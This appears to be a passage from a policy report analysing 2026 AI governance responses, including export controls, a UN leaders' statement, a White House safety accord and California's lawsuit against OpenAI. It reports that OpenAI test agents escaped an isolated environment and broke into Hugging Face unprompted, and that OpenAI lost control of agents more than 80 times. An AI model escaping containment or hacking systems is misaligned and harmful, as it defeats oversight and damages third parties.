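This episode fits the idea of conversion, since officials used an old power for a new purpose without a new statute. It also showed that one letter from an American department could cut off foreign access to a leading model overnight, which few people outside the United States had reason to expect before June. Some European lawmakers began to call this power a "kill switch". According to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, President Macron of France welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". The controls ended within weeks, but governments and companies now knew that the United States was willing to use them, and Anthropic had made promises it would not otherwise have made.

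### The July breach

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt is a scientist at Redwood Research.

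OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The label fits because the damage was far from catastrophic and the larger danger was easy to see, since no person had told the agents to attack anybody.

The breach was also one of many incidents. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), though that count includes cases much less serious than the breach. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Without the July breach, another of these incidents might have had a similar, though perhaps smaller, effect some months later.

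Officials who already had legal powers reacted first. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. METR proposed a more permanent arrangement, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside researchers would establish what an AI did, whether it deceived people, and whether its training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Aviation authorities investigate near misses in a similar way, but airlines are required to cooperate.

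### The United Nations in September

When world leaders met in New York two months after the disclosure, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Some reports said 22 countries backed it, but the official announcement gives 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the head of the European Commission.

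Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the leaders' main demands. They want AI companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

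Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, had not signed it when it launched. The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

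China's absence is harder to interpret, because it supports some international AI bodies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China may prefer an institution it helped design to one that European states propose, or it may object to inspections.

The UN was better prepared than it would have been three years earlier because the General Assembly had created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel published a brief on loss of human control on the day of the leaders' statement. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that the panel thought the July breach showed traditional safeguards failing. The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools and a way to cut agents off when they behave dangerously. It did not predict a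 severe loss of control.

UN Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI development and a multilateral framework to manage its risks, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

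Critics wanted faster action but proposed different measures. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, argued that every country should immediately require licences for AI companies and halt work on AI that improves itself. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch said a worldwide treaty would take years, but Europe and the United States could act now by enforcing their existing laws.

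Earlier events give Spielkamp's objection considerable support. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With less than a month left, governments had not agreed on any. Other international talks in 2026 had a different focus. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), adopted less than three weeks before the leaders' statement, opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

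### The White House accord

On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

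- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The signers did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

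Five of the six signers of 2026 had made a related promise three years earlier. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that Nvidia and seven others made similar commitments that September. The board committees and the regular outside check on a company's own controls went further than the 2023 promises.

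On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who were to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order and concludes that the White House had moved towards lighter regulation. This counts against the view that the breach led to stricter rules. Officials had planned in June to examine models themselves, but after the breach they asked companies to hire their own examiners.

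The accord did not cancel the June order, under which the government reviews a model's cyberattack capabilities shortly before release. The accord also covers biological and chemical dangers, and it applies while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The July breach happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### California's suit and the December deadlines

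California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its public assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

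Bonta's two main claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances, meaning harms to a whole community. This is another case of conversion, because California's lawyers are trying to use existing laws to address a problem on which Congress has not passed a new one.

The fines would be small for OpenAI unless the court counted violations very broadly. Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A court order specifying how the company must test its models would matter far more, because a judge could enforce it for years and other states could ask for the same terms.

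The newest measure came from the White House on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing one.

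### The record in one table

In the table below, "the incident" means ChatGPT's release for measures up to 2024 and the Hugging Face breach for later ones.

| Date | Measure | Binding or voluntary | New or existing body | Draft before the incident? | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2023** | China's generative AI rules | Binding | Existing | No, but related rules existed | Layering |
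| **October 2023** | Biden's executive order | Partly binding | Existing | No | Layering, then repeal |
| **November 2023** | Bletchley declaration and first safety institutes | Voluntary | New institutes | No | Layering |
| **2024** | EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding | New AI Office | Yes, in a looser form | Layering |
| **August 2025** | UN scientific panel | Advisory | New | Yes, founded before it | Layering |
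| **September 2025** | California's SB 53 | Binding | Existing | Yes, in force before it | Layering |
| **2 June 2026** | Executive order on review before release | Voluntary | Existing agencies | Yes, signed before it | Layering |
| **12–30 June 2026** | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, then lifted | Existing | Imposed before it | Conversion |
| **21 September 2026** | Leaders' statement | Voluntary | Proposes a new one | Similar calls, but no draft treaty | None yet |
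| **29 September 2026** | White House accord | Voluntary | New company committees | Similar promises in 2023 | Layering |
| **4 October 2026** | Super Intelligence Force | Advisory | New | None published | Layering |
| **16 November 2026** | California's suit | Binding if the court agrees | Existing | Yes, it uses older laws | Conversion |
| **3 December 2026** | Deadlines under the accord | Voluntary | New company teams and committees | No | Layering |

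The binding measures of 2026 used existing powers, and the new commitments were voluntary or advisory. The table contains no cases of displacement, in which a new regime replaces an old one.

The classifications involve some judgment. Someone could call the export controls a failed attempt at displacement, since officials briefly replaced voluntary review with a ban. The accord counts as layering only if companies keep their promises, because otherwise it added nothing.

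### The case that the breach opened a window

On this reading, the breach led within a few months to changes that years of argument had not produced. Within 70 days of its disclosure, rival companies had accepted the same four layers of control and the leaders of 20 countries had asked for an international institution. California went to court seven weeks later. The 1986 treaties on nuclear accidents took longer, five months from Chernobyl, but governments accepted real obligations in them.

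Some of the wording can be traced to the incidents. The six companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The leaders' statement mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Bonta based his lawsuit on the breach. Without the breach, he could not have filed the same lawsuit, and the companies' promise and the leaders' statement would probably have come later or said less about AI acting on its own.

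The June measures count against this reading because they came before the breach. The White House was already worried about AI and cyberattacks, and Anthropic was already asking for a legal process to block unsafe releases. METR's evidence that AI was speeding up research would have caused alarm in November even without the breach. The breach may have shifted concern from people misusing AI to AI misbehaving by itself, without changing how much governments were willing to demand.

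Preparation also mattered less than the Chatham House argument suggests. The UN panel was ready with expert advice, and companies already knew how to work with outside testers. But no government had put forward a draft treaty, and the leaders could only ask UN members to "explore" an institution. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and about 20 countries had favourable politics, but there was no finished proposal. The US president also opposed international control.

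### The case that 2026 added another layer

A gradualist would begin this account in 2023 or earlier. Companies first made promises about testing, then worked with government institutes. Californian legislators made published safety frameworks compulsory in 2025, and in 2026 companies promised outside audits and board committees. Each step built on existing practices, which would explain why six competitors could agree so quickly. For example, Anthropic had worked with the American government, the British institute and several private organisations to test Fable 5's safeguards before launching it.

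Routine work continued throughout. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes the agencies' responses, including model evaluations, new standards and purchasing programmes. Few of these steps made headlines, but a company that sells AI to the government may have to deal with them every week.

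The weakness of this reading is that new promises can replace old ones instead of adding to them. Suppose each round of commitments adds ten safety practices, and companies drop half of their practices before the next round. They would have 10 practices after the first round, 15 after the second and 17.5 on average after the third, but never more than 20. If they dropped only a tenth each time, the total could approach 100. Whether the practices accumulate therefore depends mostly on how many survive between rounds, and nobody has published a good measure of that for the promises of 2023.

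Other governments can also remove layers of AI rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York has also passed laws on advanced models. It adds that members of both parties in Congress had circulated a draft federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's law and kept the federal rules voluntary, the United States could end 2027 with fewer binding AI duties than it had at the start of the year.

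### The case that the window may close

A crisis can make several outcomes possible and still change little. On this reading, the breach made strong rules possible for a while, and the accord helped politicians and companies get through that period without adopting any. French governments responded similarly to executive pay scandals, referring each one to an industry committee. The companies now control most of the timetable. They will choose their auditors, write their own minimum standards and decide how much to publish.

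Events after ChatGPT give this view some support. Biden's order lasted about 15 months, the focus of the summits moved from safety to opportunity, and SB 1047 failed after months of public debate. The breach also hurt few people directly, so voters may remember it less well than a blackout or a bank failure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company's management was responsible, not a group of AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao. If most politicians agreed with him, they might treat the breach as one company's failure and see no need to regulate the others.

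But the same history contains counterexamples. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047 within about a year, and the EU kept its rules on general-purpose models. Some of what started in 2026 doesn't depend on public attention. A court will keep hearing California's case after newspapers lose interest, and lawyers may use the evidence to force the release of internal documents. Companies can fairly easily wait out a single scandal, but new incidents could keep bringing the subject back, and a company that had more than 80 during testing is likely to have more.

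The evidence up to early December best fits a mix of gradual change and a turning point. The breach sped up commitments and changed their content, but most of them added new layers to existing company practice. Whether the breach was a critical juncture depends on what becomes hard to reverse. Almost nothing adopted since July would be hard to reverse today, and a company could leave the accord just by announcing it.

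### What to look for in 2027

The first useful evidence should arrive within weeks, when the companies either name their auditors or miss the deadline. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around 1 February. After that, these observations would help to separate the readings:

| If this reading is right | In 2027 we should see | We should not see |
|---|---|---|
| **The breach opened a window for lasting rules** | A law or court order that makes outside audits compulsory and cites the incidents of 2026, or formal talks on an international institution | Governments adopting the same rules in places where the breach got little attention |
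| **Governance is growing by layers** | Auditors using increasingly similar methods, insurers or large customers asking for their reports, and small extensions of existing laws even in a year without a major incident | A long gap in activity followed by one sweeping law |
| **The window is closing** | Missed deadlines without consequences, audits that nobody outside can read, and Congress overriding state laws without replacing them | Companies keeping costly controls after attention has moved elsewhere |

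Only some of these observations would be strong evidence. Companies hiring auditors by 31 December would fit all three readings, since hiring an auditor costs little. The evidence would be much stronger if an auditor reported a serious problem and a company delayed a profitable model because of it.

A year without new legislation would also be weaker evidence than many people will assume. Suppose someone considers the three readings equally likely. She thinks the chance of a compulsory federal audit by the end of 2027 is 40% if the breach opened a real window, 15% if governance is growing by layers, and 5% if the window is closing. If Congress passes such a law, her confidence in the open window should rise from 33% to 67%, because 40/(40 + 15 + 5) = 0.67. If Congress passes nothing, it should fall only to 25%. The drop is small because most legislation takes longer than a year, even at a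 turning point. These percentages are invented, but anyone who holds one of the readings could write down their own now and check them in December 2027.

Another serious incident would make it harder to tell whether the events of 2026 had mattered. If agents caused a much worse breach in March and Congress passed an audit law in June, people would credit the March breach. Historians would then have to check whether the legislators copied the accord's four layers, hired people from the new audit teams, or started from a draft written after the Hugging Face incident.
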